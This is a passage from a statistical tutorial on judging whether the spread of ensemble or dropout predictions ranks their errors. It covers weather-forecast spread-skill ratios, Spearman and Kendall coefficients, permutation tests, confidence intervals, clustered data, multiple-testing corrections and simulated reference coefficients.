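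Hoarau proves that in such a model the spread contains no information about the answer beyond the mean. Among retinal images with a mean disease probability of 0.7, 70% would be diseased whether the passes agreed closely or not. The spread could still correlate with wrong answers, because it must be small when the mean is near 0 or 1 and can be larger when the mean is near 0.5, where wrong answers are most common. But the mean alone, which comes from the same passes, would then rank the errors at least as well. A correlation between spread and wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that the spread is useful unless someone also compares the spread with the mean.

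### The spread-skill ratio in weather forecasting

Weather centres have run sets of forecasts, called ensembles, since the early 1990s. They usually run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters observe the actual weather a few days later, so they can compare spread with error across many forecasts.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, describe a neural weather model from Google DeepMind that is close to the subject of repeated stochastic passes. It starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast, and fresh noise gives a different forecast. They compared 50 such forecasts at a time with the weather of 2019, using the spread-skill ratio:

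ratio = √((T + 1)/T) × root mean sample variance / root mean squared error of the mean

The averages run over all dates and places. Under exchangeability, the ratio should be about 1. A lower ratio suggests overconfidence, and a higher one too much spread. If five passes had an average sample variance of 2.5 and an average squared error of 36 over a set of X-rays, the ratio would be 0.29. The variances need to be averaged before taking the root, because standard deviations of 1 and 3 average to 2, but the root of their average variance is 2.24.

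GenCast's ratio was close to 1 for forecasts at least two or three days ahead. An older neural model, GraphCast, gives the same forecast every time, so Price and colleagues had to randomly vary its starting conditions to obtain any spread. Its ratio was below 1 for almost all variables and forecast lengths, meaning the spread was still too small to match its errors.

Some weather models are trained directly for a suitable spread. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) used a loss based on the continuous ranked probability score, which is the average distance between the forecasts and the truth minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. The subtraction rewards spread, and on average the score is best when the forecasts have the same distribution as the truth. The usual dropout training does not reward spread.

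The ratio can be 1 even when variance ranks the inputs badly by error, because it compares only two averages. Suppose half the inputs have a variance of 1 and a squared error of 9, and the other half have a variance of 9 and a squared error of 1. With many passes, the ratio is 1, but the inputs with the higher variance have the lower error.

### Why a matching spread and error are not enough

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, argue that the ratio of spread to error cannot establish that an ensemble weather forecast is reliable. They break exchangeability down into conditions on means, variances and covariances. Over many days, the forecasts must have the same mean and variance as the truth, and two forecasts must vary together as much as a forecast and the truth do. The difference between expected spread and expected squared error combines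 violations of all three conditions, which can cancel each other out.

In the constructed examples, the true weather has mean 0 and variance 1. For a large ensemble, the spread is the variance of the forecasts minus the covariance between them. The squared error is 1 plus the covariance between forecasts, minus twice the forecasts' covariance with the truth, plus the squared bias.

| Defect | Variance of forecasts | Covariance between forecasts | Covariance with truth | Bias | Spread | Squared error |
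|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too variable | 4.00 | 3.30 | 1.80 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Not variable enough | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Too low | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the first case, the forecasts are too extreme. When they predict unusual heat, the actual temperature tends to be among the mildest of the forecast values, and they predict extreme events too often. The forecasts share this systematic error, and their average spread happens to be just large enough to cover it.

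The rank histogram, another common check, also fails here. It counts how often the truth comes lowest, second lowest and so on among the forecasts, and it should be flat for reliable forecasts. It was flat in the first two cases. Bonev and colleagues took ratios near 1 as a sign of "interchangeability between observations and ensemble members" and cited rank histograms as confirmation. Their forecasts may well be reliable, but these two checks do not prove it.

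The problem also occurs in real forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner examined two summer months of five-day temperature forecasts from the Canadian ensemble. Over a large part of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied more than the actual temperatures. Spread and error still matched after the average bias was removed, although the forecasts predicted extreme heat too often.

A mismatch can also mislead, because a spread smaller than the squared error does not always need widening. In one of Dirkson and Buehner's cases, the forecasts have twice the standard deviation of the truth, the spread is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0. Adding random noise to each forecast raises the spread to 1.0, which matches the error. Halving each forecast's distance from the long-term average instead lowers both the spread and the error to 0.1 and makes the forecasts reliable. Dirkson and Buehner therefore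 recommend checking the means, variances and correlations separately.

Forecasters also measure whether spread and error rise and fall together from day to day, which is closer to a rank correlation. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation, because the spread predicts only the typical error and the truth may fall near the mean by chance on any day. They expect the correlation to be higher where the spread varies more, and they expect the spread to be most informative when it is unusually large or small.

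Scher and Messori (2020), in *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, measured this correlation for a neural network, using four ways to produce different forecasts. One was dropout, which they switched on for forecasting but not in training. All four gave correlations of roughly 0.45 to 0.65, comparable to those of a conventional weather model whose forecasts were much more accurate. The settings that gave the highest correlation did not give the most accurate forecasts. For dropout, correlation was highest at a rate of 1%, ten times the rate that was best for accuracy. With the two methods that disturb the input, stronger disturbances raised the correlation at most forecast lengths but made the forecasts clearly worse.

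## Computing Spearman's coefficient and its p-value

Computing Spearman's coefficient requires the spread and the absolute error of every prediction in the test set. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the coefficient in 1904. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, note that Francis Galton apparently worked with correlations between ranks around 1875 but published nothing explicit about them.

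### From values to ranks

For a test set of n predictions, the calculation has three steps.

1. Rank the spreads from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. Call these ranks a₁ to aₙ.
2. Rank the absolute errors in the same way. Call these ranks b₁ to bₙ.
3. Compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks:

r = Σ(aᵢ − m)(bᵢ − m) / √[Σ(aᵢ − m)² × Σ(bᵢ − m)²]

Here m = (n + 1)/2 is the average rank. The numerator is large and positive if predictions with above-average spread ranks also have above-average error ranks. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

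If no two spreads and no two errors are equal, both lists contain the numbers 1 to n in some order, so each sum of squares under the root is n(n² − 1)/12. The formula then simplifies to:

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ is the difference between a prediction's two ranks. If the two orders are identical, every difference is zero and r is 1.

Tied values each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, so spreads of 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 get the ranks 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5. Ties at 0 can arise when a classifier is so confident that all its passes give the same rounded probability.

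The short formula is wrong when there are ties. *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a documentation page for the Python library SciPy, has an example with measurements of two substances in seven human livers. Each list of measurements contains one tied pair. The general formula gives 0.700, while the short one would give 0.705. The difference is small here but can grow with the number of ties.

Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) point out in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* that ties can also stop the coefficient from reaching 1. Suppose four of eight spreads are 0, the other four are 1, and the four largest errors all belong to the predictions with spread 1. This is the best possible arrangement, but the coefficient is only 0.87. Yes-or-no errors in classification are an extreme case. If all the spreads are equal, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

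### Rescaling and signed errors

Any increasing rescaling of the spread, such as taking logarithms or switching from variance to standard deviation, keeps the order and therefore the coefficient. Squaring the absolute errors doesn't change the coefficient either. Dividing each X-ray's standard deviation by its own predicted age can change the order, because the divisor varies from X-ray to X-ray.

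The coefficient must be computed from absolute errors, because a spread is supposed to indicate the size of an error, not its direction. Suppose eight X-rays, in order of increasing spread, have errors of +1, −2, +3, −4, +5, −6, +7 and −8 months. The absolute errors are in the same order as the spreads, so the coefficient is 1. If the errors keep their signs, −8 ranks as the smallest and +7 as the largest, although they belong to the two X-rays with the largest spreads, and the coefficient drops to −0.19.

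Signed errors are still useful in a plot, which can show a pattern that a single correlation coefficient cannot represent. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, plots them against the uncertainty and looks for a fan that widens on both sides of zero.

### One confident mistake and one false alarm

The table shows two invented sets of eight predictions, each sorted by increasing spread. In the first set, the prediction with the smallest spread has the largest error, which makes it a confident mistake. In the second, the prediction with the largest spread has the smallest error, which makes it a false alarm. Among the other seven predictions in each set, error increases with spread.

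| Spread rank | Error rank, confident mistake | d² | Error rank, false alarm | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 49 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Sum | | 56 | | 56 |

Both sets give r = 1 − 6 × 56/(8 × 63) = 0.33. They must agree, because one set is the other with spread and error swapped, and swapping the two lists doesn't change r.

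However, the relationship people want between spread and error runs in only one direction. According to Pernot, large errors should occur only where the uncertainty is large, so a small uncertainty should mean a small error. A confident mistake violates this relationship, but a false alarm is compatible with it because a prediction with a large uncertainty can still be close to the truth by luck.

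If the spread is calibrated and the errors follow a normal distribution, a small error with a large spread is far more likely than a large error with a small spread. With a standard deviation of 8 months, about one error in ten is smaller than 1 month. With a standard deviation of 1 month, the probability of an error of 8 months or more is less than one in a trillion. A false alarm means a doctor reviews an X-ray unnecessarily, while a large error with a small spread goes unchecked.

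Chance also lowers the coefficient, even when the spread is accurate, because a prediction with a large spread can still have a small error. Whitaker and Loughe made this argument for weather forecasts. In an example from Pernot, the rank coefficient was 0.49 for 1,000 simulated predictions whose errors came from normal distributions with exactly the stated standard deviations.

### Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients on the same data

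Ranks also don't show how large a confident mistake is. Suppose the standard deviations in the first set are 1 to 8 months and the errors are 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 months. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are then both 0.33. If the error of 8 months becomes 40, Spearman's coefficient stays at 0.33 but Pearson's falls to −0.44. This resistance to extreme values is usually an advantage. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, found that with heavy-tailed data, choosing Spearman's coefficient could reduce the variation from sample to sample by about 20%, which is a good reason to prefer it when extreme values are flukes. In a test of uncertainty, though, the extreme error may be the one for which the spread should have been large, so the largest errors are worth examining individually.

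Kendall's coefficient compares predictions two at a time. It is the share of pairs in which the larger spread goes with the larger error, minus the share in which it goes with the smaller error. Eight predictions form 28 pairs. In both sets, the misplaced prediction is out of order with the seven others and the remaining 21 pairs agree, so the coefficient is (21 − 7)/28 = 0.5 and doesn't distinguish the two sets either. Spearman's coefficient is lower here because it squares the one rank difference of 7. More often it is higher. For independent variables in large samples, as Pohle and colleagues recount, it is about 1.5 times Kendall's. A Spearman coefficient of 0.3 in one paper therefore doesn't indicate the same strength of association as a Kendall coefficient of 0.3 in another.

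### Testing against independence

Eight predictions could give a coefficient of 0.33 by chance. The usual test starts from the null hypothesis that spread and error are independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. The p-value is the probability, under this hypothesis, of a coefficient at least as extreme as the observed one. A common approximation converts the coefficient into

t = r√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)]

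and compares it with Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. For the two example sets, t = 0.333 × √(6/0.889) = 0.87. With 6 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.42. If spread and error were unrelated, some 42% of test sets of this size would give a coefficient at least this far from zero.

A permutation test works without such a curve by shuffling the errors among the predictions. If spread and error are independent, each error could equally well have belonged to any of the predictions, so the shuffled data show which correlations chance alone produces.

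1. Compute the coefficient for the real data.
2. Keep the spreads where they are and shuffle the errors among the predictions.
3. Compute the coefficient for the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this for every possible arrangement or, in a larger test set, for several thousand random shuffles.
5. Take the share of coefficients that are at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

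With random shuffles, the real arrangement should count as one of them, so that p can never be zero. Eight predictions have only 8! = 40,320 arrangements, so a computer can go through them all. This gives a p-value of about 0.43, almost the same as the approximation.

The agreement is not always this close. For the seven livers, SciPy's example gives a one-sided p-value of 0.040 from the t distribution and 0.046 from all 5,040 arrangements. SciPy's developers consider the default p-value accurate only above 500 observations and suggest a permutation test for smaller samples. This threshold seems cautious for ordinary p-values, but the approximation fails at the extremes. If eight predictions are in perfect order, the formula for t divides by zero, whereas the permutation test gives a p-value of 2/40,320, or about 0.00005. A permutation test on a few hundred predictions takes seconds, so there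 is little reason to avoid it.

Ties are not a serious problem for either test if the coefficient comes from the general formula. The permutation test handles them automatically, because the shuffled data contain the same ties. For the approximation, Pohle and colleagues prove that, under independence, ties do not change the large-sample variance of this version of the coefficient.

#### One-sided and two-sided versions

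The p-value of 0.42 is two-sided, so it counts coefficients of −0.33 or lower as well as those of 0.33 or higher. A one-sided test counts only the positive ones, which halves the p-value to 0.21. The one-sided test is reasonable here because the claim is that larger spreads go with larger errors, but the researcher has to choose it before seeing the data. Someone who switches to it after finding a two-sided p-value of 0.08 is just halving the number to get under 0.05. A two-sided test can also detect a spread that ranks the errors backwards, which a user would want to know. SciPy's default is two-sided, so a p-value reported without comment is probably two-sided.

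#### Dependent but uncorrelated

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because two quantities can depend on each other without either tending to rise or fall with the other. For example, if the spread is calibrated, it determines how widely the signed errors scatter, but its correlation with them is about zero because positive and negative errors balance out.

The permutation test is exact for testing independence, but both it and the t approximation can have the wrong error rate when testing for zero correlation. Yu and Hutson simulated several kinds of dependent but uncorrelated data and counted how often each test wrongly indicated a positive correlation at the 5% level. On one heavy-tailed distribution, the t test's error rate rose from 6.3% with 10 observations to 7.3% with 200. On points spread evenly around a circle, it was only about 1% with 10 observations.

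Their remedy is to divide the coefficient by an estimate of its own standard deviation, for the real data and again for every shuffle, and then compare these ratios. The squared estimate is

τ² = mean of (aᵢ − m)²(bᵢ − m)² / [mean of (aᵢ − m)² × mean of (bᵢ − m)²]

This studentized version stayed close to 5% on all the distributions tested, even with 10 observations. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains why it works for correlations in general. The test is exact under independence and becomes correct for zero correlation as the sample grows. With absolute errors, the ordinary permutation test is a valid test of independence, but a small p-value from it is evidence only that spread and error are related in some way. The studentized version is better for a claim about the correlation itself.

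### Confidence intervals

A p-value doesn't indicate how strong the correlation is likely to be. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, from a procedure that would cover the true coefficient in 95% of repeated test sets. Coefficients close to −1 or 1 have a lopsided distribution, because they cannot go past the limit. The Fisher transformation corrects for this by stretching the scale near both ends:

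z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The interval for z is z ± 1.96 standard errors, and the inverse transformation converts its endpoints back to correlations. Many people use √[1.06/(n − 3)] as the standard error. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed √[(1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)] as an improvement.

In the eight-item example, z is 0.347 and Bonett and Wright's standard error is 0.459. The interval for z runs from −0.554 to 1.247, which corresponds to correlations from −0.50 to 0.85. The eight predictions are therefore compatible with a spread that ranks errors backwards, one that ranks them very well, or anything in between. If 1,000 predictions had given the same coefficient, the interval for the correlation would be 0.28 to 0.39.

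Both standard errors assume that some increasing rescaling would make spread and error jointly normal. The one-way relationship makes this doubtful, because joint normality implies the same pattern at both ends of the scale, whereas here small spreads should come only with small errors and large spreads with errors of every size. Pohle and colleagues consider the common approximations inaccurate and instead estimate the standard error from the data, by measuring how much each observation contributes to the coefficient's variability. Their method works in large samples whatever the form of the relationship, with or without ties, and they provide an R package for it.

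The bootstrap also avoids assuming normality. It draws n predictions at random from the test set with replacement, keeping each spread paired with its error, and computes Spearman's coefficient for the new set. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the coefficients form the 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap works poorly with eight predictions. About 34% of the resamples omit the one misplaced prediction, and the remaining predictions in those resamples are in perfect order, so the coefficient is exactly 1. The bootstrap interval runs from −0.54 to 1.00 for both example sets, and an upper limit of 1 makes no sense for data that include an obvious misordering. The Fisher interval is a reasonable rough guide for a test set this small, but the data are too few for a precise estimate. With several hundred predictions or more, the bootstrap or the method of Pohle and colleagues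 is safer, provided the predictions are independent.

Small samples also pull the coefficient slightly towards zero. De Winter and colleagues report that, for normally distributed variables with a true Spearman coefficient of 0.786, the average coefficient is 0.688 in samples of 5 and 0.758 in samples of 20. The shift is smaller for weaker correlations. For example, a true value of 0.191 averages 0.182 in samples of 20. These shifts are negligible compared with the width of the intervals at those sample sizes.

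## What a small p-value leaves open

The relationship between spread and error can be too weak to be useful even when the p-value is small. The standard tests assume that the predictions are independent and that the researcher chose one measure of spread beforehand. When either assumption fails, the p-value is usually too small.

### Test-set size

The t statistic is roughly the coefficient times the square root of the number of predictions, so almost any coefficient becomes significant in a large enough test set. A coefficient of 0.03 on 10,000 independent predictions gives t = 0.03 × √(9,998/0.9991) = 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.003. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.05, so the correlation is almost certainly weak.

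An ordering this weak is nearly useless. If spread and error follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, the prediction with the larger spread has the larger error in 51% of pairs. A doctor who reviewed the 20% of X-rays with the largest spread would find about 21% of the largest fifth of errors, compared with 20% if she picked X-rays at random.

| Independent predictions | Smallest coefficient with p < 0.05 |
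|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

A useful signal can miss significance in a small test set. A coefficient of 0.40 on 20 X-rays has a p-value of about 0.08, although it is not far below the 0.49 that Pernot obtained in a simulation with exactly correct uncertainties. The confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.73, so the test set is too small to distinguish no correlation from a strong one. If the true coefficient is 0.40, the power of the test, which is its probability of reaching p < 0.05, is only about 40% with 20 predictions and about 80% with 50. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing language models, includes power calculations because standard test sets in language processing are often too small to reliably detect the effects that papers report.

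### Predictions that resemble each other

Test sets often contain groups of similar items, such as pixels of one image, frames of one video, related molecules, or questions written from one template. If one frame has a large spread and a large error, the next frame probably does too. The second frame then adds little new evidence, but the usual test treats it as an independent observation.

The effect on the coefficient follows from its numerator, which adds up one product per prediction: the spread rank times the error rank, each measured from the average rank. For independent predictions, the variances of these products simply add up. Within a group, the products also vary together, which adds covariances. If spread and error are unrelated, the covariance of two products is the covariance of the two spread ranks times that of the two error ranks. For groups of k predictions, the variance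 of the coefficient therefore grows by a factor of about

1 + (k − 1) × cₛ × cₑ

where cₛ is the correlation between the spread ranks of two predictions from the same group, and cₑ is the same for error ranks. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give this approximation for regression slopes, which are closely related to correlations.

Suppose a test set has 2,000 predictions in groups of 20, with cₛ = 0.6 and cₑ = 0.5. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6.7, so the effective sample size is about 2,000/6.7 ≈ 300 independent predictions. A coefficient of 0.08 has a p-value of about 0.0003 with 2,000 independent predictions, but about 0.17 with 300.

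Adding predictions to each group barely raises the effective size. With 200 predictions in each of the same 100 groups, the test set has 20,000 predictions but an effective size of only about 330. Unequal group sizes also reduce the effective size. To account for them, Cameron and Miller replace k − 1 with the average group size minus 1, plus the ratio of the variance of the sizes to their average. If half of the 100 groups have 5 predictions and half have 35, the factor rises from 6.7 to about 10, and the effective size falls to about 200.

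The factor is 1 if either cₛ or cₑ is zero, because clustered spreads cannot consistently match errors that fall at random. However, even a very small correlation can matter when groups are large. Cameron and Miller recount an analysis of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 US states, where the variable of interest had a single value per state. The unexplained part of earnings had a correlation of only 0.032 within states, yet the variance was 13.3 times larger than the standard formula gave. The same could happen in an evaluation that assigns one spread to a whole image and compares it with the errors of thousands of pixels.

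*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much grouped questions increase the standard error of language models' average scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which treats questions as independent. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test. The same groups would usually inflate the standard error of a rank correlation less, because that inflation depends on the product of two within-group correlations, while the inflation for an average depends on only one.

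The similarity between video frames or between pixels fades with distance, so they don't form sharp groups. Statisticians have used an effective sample size for such series since Bartlett proposed one in 1935, according to *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024). Suppose the correlation between frames shrinks by a constant factor with each step, and let q be the correlation between neighbouring frames in spread multiplied by the same correlation in error. The effective size is then about n(1 − q)/(1 + q). Two minutes of video at 25 frames per second contain 3,000 frames. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9 in both spread and error, q is 0.81 and the effective size is about 315. As with groups, *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) notes that no correction is necessary if either series has no such dependence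 between its own values.

For pixels, *SpatialPack* (2016) describes a t-test that uses an estimated effective sample size. *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) instead compares the observed correlation with correlations from artificial maps that vary as smoothly as the real ones. In one of its examples, two maps have a correlation of 0.493, but the standard p-value is far too low because both maps vary smoothly.

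An ordinary permutation test has the same problem. Shuffling scatters each group's errors over the whole test set, so the shuffled coefficients vary as little as if all 2,000 predictions were independent. If the groups are the same size, shuffling the errors in whole blocks, one block per group, avoids this.

### Coefficients and resampling by group

One remedy is to compute a coefficient within each group and treat these coefficients as the data. With 100 independent groups, the standard error of the average coefficient is the standard deviation of the coefficients divided by 10. *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* did this for each brain scan, which removes the dependence between pixels, but its 3,064 images came from only 233 patients, so they are still grouped by patient.

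The average of these coefficients measures something different from the coefficient for the whole test set. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, distinguish a coefficient within groups from one between groups, which they define using each group's median values. For large groups, the overall coefficient is approximately

√(cₛcₑ) × between-group coefficient + √[(1 − cₛ)(1 − cₑ)] × within-group coefficient

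With cₛ = 0.6 and cₑ = 0.5, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. An overall coefficient of 0.33 could then come from a between-group coefficient of 0.6 and a within-group coefficient of zero. In a set of scans, such a spread would help a doctor decide which scans to check but not which pixels in a scan are wrong. The two coefficients can also cancel, as when a between-group coefficient of 0.4 and a within-group coefficient of about −0.5 give an overall value of zero. It is therefore worth reporting both, or at least the one that matches the intended use.

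The other remedy, resampling whole groups instead of single predictions, keeps the overall coefficient and corrects its confidence interval. This bootstrap draws 100 groups at random with replacement and includes every prediction from each group drawn. *evalci* uses it for repeated answers to the same question, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

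Both remedies need a reasonable number of groups, and a test set of five images has only five, even if it contains 300,000 pixels. Cameron and Miller warn that standard errors adjusted for grouping are still too small when there are few groups, which can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the data. The same caution presumably applies to the bootstrap.

### Related but uncorrelated

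Even with independent predictions, the permutation test can reject when the correlation is zero, because it tests independence. Suppose error rises with spread on X-rays from one hospital and falls just as steeply on X-rays from another. If each hospital supplies half the test set, the overall correlation is zero, and spread alone cannot rank the pooled X-rays by error. But spread and error are still dependent, because extreme spreads go with very small or very large errors. The products in the correlation's numerator are therefore larger in magnitude than in shuffled data, and the coefficient varies more across test sets than across shuffles.

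Yu and Hutson simulated this case with correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 in the two halves. At a nominal level of 5%, the one-sided t and permutation tests wrongly indicated a positive correlation 9 to 10% of the time, at every sample size from 10 to 200. Their studentized permutation test did so 4.9 to 5.7% of the time.

More data does not correct the error rate. *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients* (DiCiccio and Romano, 2015) proves this for the ordinary correlation coefficient and shows that the permutation test can also get the sign wrong. When the true correlation is slightly negative, a sample can easily give a significant positive coefficient. A researcher could then recommend the spread as a signal of error even though its correlation with error is slightly negative. Studentizing the coefficient controls both kinds of mistake in large samples.

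Yu and Hutson tested the correlation between the activity of two genes in 18 breast cancer samples. The coefficient was 0.41, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033 from the ordinary permutation test and 0.081 from the studentized one. In the full set of about 1,200 samples, nearly all the tests gave p-values above 0.5, so the positive correlation in the 18 samples was probably due to chance.

This problem is usually smaller than the one caused by groups. An error rate of 10% instead of 5% corresponds to a variance about 1.6 times too large, compared with 6.7 times in the example with groups of 20. An error of that size can change whether a p-value of 0.03 should count as significant, but it hardly matters for a p-value of 0.000001.

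### Comparing two signals on the same predictions

Separate p-values don't show which of two signals, such as dropout spread and deep ensemble disagreement, ranks the errors better. One signal may have p = 0.03 and the other p = 0.08 even though their correlation coefficients are almost equal.

Separate confidence intervals are also too pessimistic, because they ignore that both signals face the same test set. An unusually hard set of X-rays tends to move both coefficients in the same direction, so their difference varies less than either coefficient alone would suggest. A paired bootstrap makes use of this:

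1. Draw predictions at random with replacement, or whole groups if the data have groups. Keep both signals and the errors together for each prediction.
2. Compute the coefficient for each signal and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Suppose the coefficients are 0.30 and 0.22 on 200 X-rays, each with a standard error of about 0.07. If they were independent, the difference of 0.08 would have a standard error of 0.10 and an interval from −0.11 to 0.27. If their correlation across the resamples is 0.9 instead, the standard error is 0.03 by Miller's formula for paired differences, √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × 0.9 × SE₁ × SE₂). The interval then runs from 0.02 to 0.14, which excludes zero.

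If the signals come from different networks, each input has two errors as well as two spreads. The pairing still works, but the difference reflects both the networks' errors and the quality of their spreads.

Paired tests can detect differences too small to matter. In the brain tumour study, changing how the training images were varied moved the average Pearson coefficient by less than 0.05, with p-values below 0.001. Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, compared the accuracy of tumour outlines with and without Monte Carlo dropout on 126 patients. For one network, the average overlap with the correct whole-tumour outline was 0.853 with dropout and 0.860 without it, a difference they call clinically negligible despite p < 0.001. The confidence interval for a difference is more informative than its p-value because readers can compare the interval with the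 smallest improvement worth having.

### Choosing a signal on the test set

A p-value is valid for a signal that the researcher chose without looking at the test errors. Suppose someone tries five dropout rates with four measures of spread, and none of the 20 signals is related to the errors. If the signals were independent of each other, the probability that at least one reaches p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Signals from the same network resemble each other, so the real probability is lower, but it is still above 5%.

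Such a search also inflates the coefficient. On 200 predictions, the best of 20 independent, worthless signals has an average coefficient of about 0.13. The dropout rate allows this kind of selection because changing it can reorder the spreads, as it did for the four California house values.

The simplest solution is to choose settings such as the dropout rate on data separate from the test set. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tried dropout rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on 100 examples for each pair of language model and math dataset, then tested the best rate on other problems. The best rate varied between models and datasets, and four of the five models did better with a higher rate on the hardest problems. With only 100 examples, a rank coefficient has a standard error of about 0.1, so a search this small may well miss the best rate. Missing it lowers performance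 somewhat but doesn't bias the p-value on the test set.

The split has to keep each group's data together, or images of one patient may influence both the choice and the test. Wong and colleagues split their data by patient for this reason.

If no separate data are available, the p-value must account for every signal tried. *evalci* offers Holm's correction across all comparisons, including those that would go unreported. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. With 20 signals, a smallest p-value of 0.004 becomes 0.08. A permutation test can be less strict because it accounts for correlation between the signals. It shuffles the errors in the same way for all 20 signals, records the largest of the 20 coefficients, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as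 large as the largest coefficient from the unshuffled data.

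## The coefficient a perfectly calibrated signal would get

Even a coefficient with a sound p-value and a narrow confidence interval needs a reference value, and the obvious choice is 1. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) equates 1 with perfect agreement and treats higher values as better. Researchers disagree about how to judge anything lower. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes three conclusions from chemistry. One team found coefficients from 0.2 to 0.65 and called its uncertainty a useful proxy for error. Another got 0.52 and warned against trusting the ranking. A third, whose best method reached 0.34 on one dataset, concluded that no method did particularly well. It is hard to say which team was right without knowing what coefficient a correct uncertainty would have got on the same molecules.

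### Why a correct uncertainty stays below 1

The correlation between spread and error can be rather low even for a perfect model, according to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Spread skill correlation*, because a standard deviation gives the typical size of errors rather than the size of a particular one. The correlation depends on how much the uncertainties vary from one prediction to another.

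Suppose two predictions have independent normal errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, where k = σ₂/σ₁ is at least 1. There is an exact formula for the probability that the prediction with the larger uncertainty also has the larger error.

1. Write the errors as σ₁z₁ and σ₂z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution.
2. The second error is larger in absolute size if |z₁| < k|z₂|.
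3. On a plot with z₁ across and z₂ up, the points that meet this condition fill two opposite wedges around the vertical axis. Each wedge extends by an angle of arctan k to either side of the axis.
4. The point (z₁, z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the probability is the wedges' share of the full circle, 4 arctan k/(2π).

Therefore:

probability of the right order = (2/π) arctan(σ₂/σ₁)

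| Ratio of the standard deviations | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.94 |

If the prediction for one X-ray has twice the standard deviation of the prediction for another, it still has the smaller error 30% of the time. If the standard deviation is ten times as large, this falls to 6%.

The expected value of Kendall's coefficient is twice the average of these probabilities over all pairs, minus 1. For standard deviations spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the average probability is about 0.61, so Kendall's coefficient would be about 0.21. Spearman's is about 1.5 times as large at this level, or 0.31. Rasmussen and colleagues also got 0.31 when they simulated normal errors with standard deviations in this range, and 0.55 with a much wider range. They consider the narrower range more reasonable for chemical data, where the largest uncertainties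 are roughly three times the smallest.

Pearson's coefficient has a fixed ceiling. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, cite a result that Houtekamer published in 1993 for perfect weather ensembles. However much the spread varies from day to day, its correlation with the absolute error cannot exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80. If c is the standard deviation of the uncertainties divided by their mean, the correlation for normal errors is

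0.80 × c / √(c² + 0.36)

This gives 0.36 to 0.53 over the range of spread variability that Grimit and Mass describe as typical of real forecasts. Spearman's coefficient has no such ceiling, because nearly every pair falls in the right order when the uncertainties range widely enough, but few test sets have a range anywhere near that wide.

### Simulating a reference coefficient

Since the best achievable coefficient depends on how much the uncertainties vary, it has to come from the test set itself. Rasmussen and colleagues propose a simulation:

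1. Take the stated standard deviation of each prediction in the test set, and set the real errors aside.
2. For each prediction, draw a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation.
3. Compute Spearman's coefficient between the standard deviations and the absolute values of the drawn errors.
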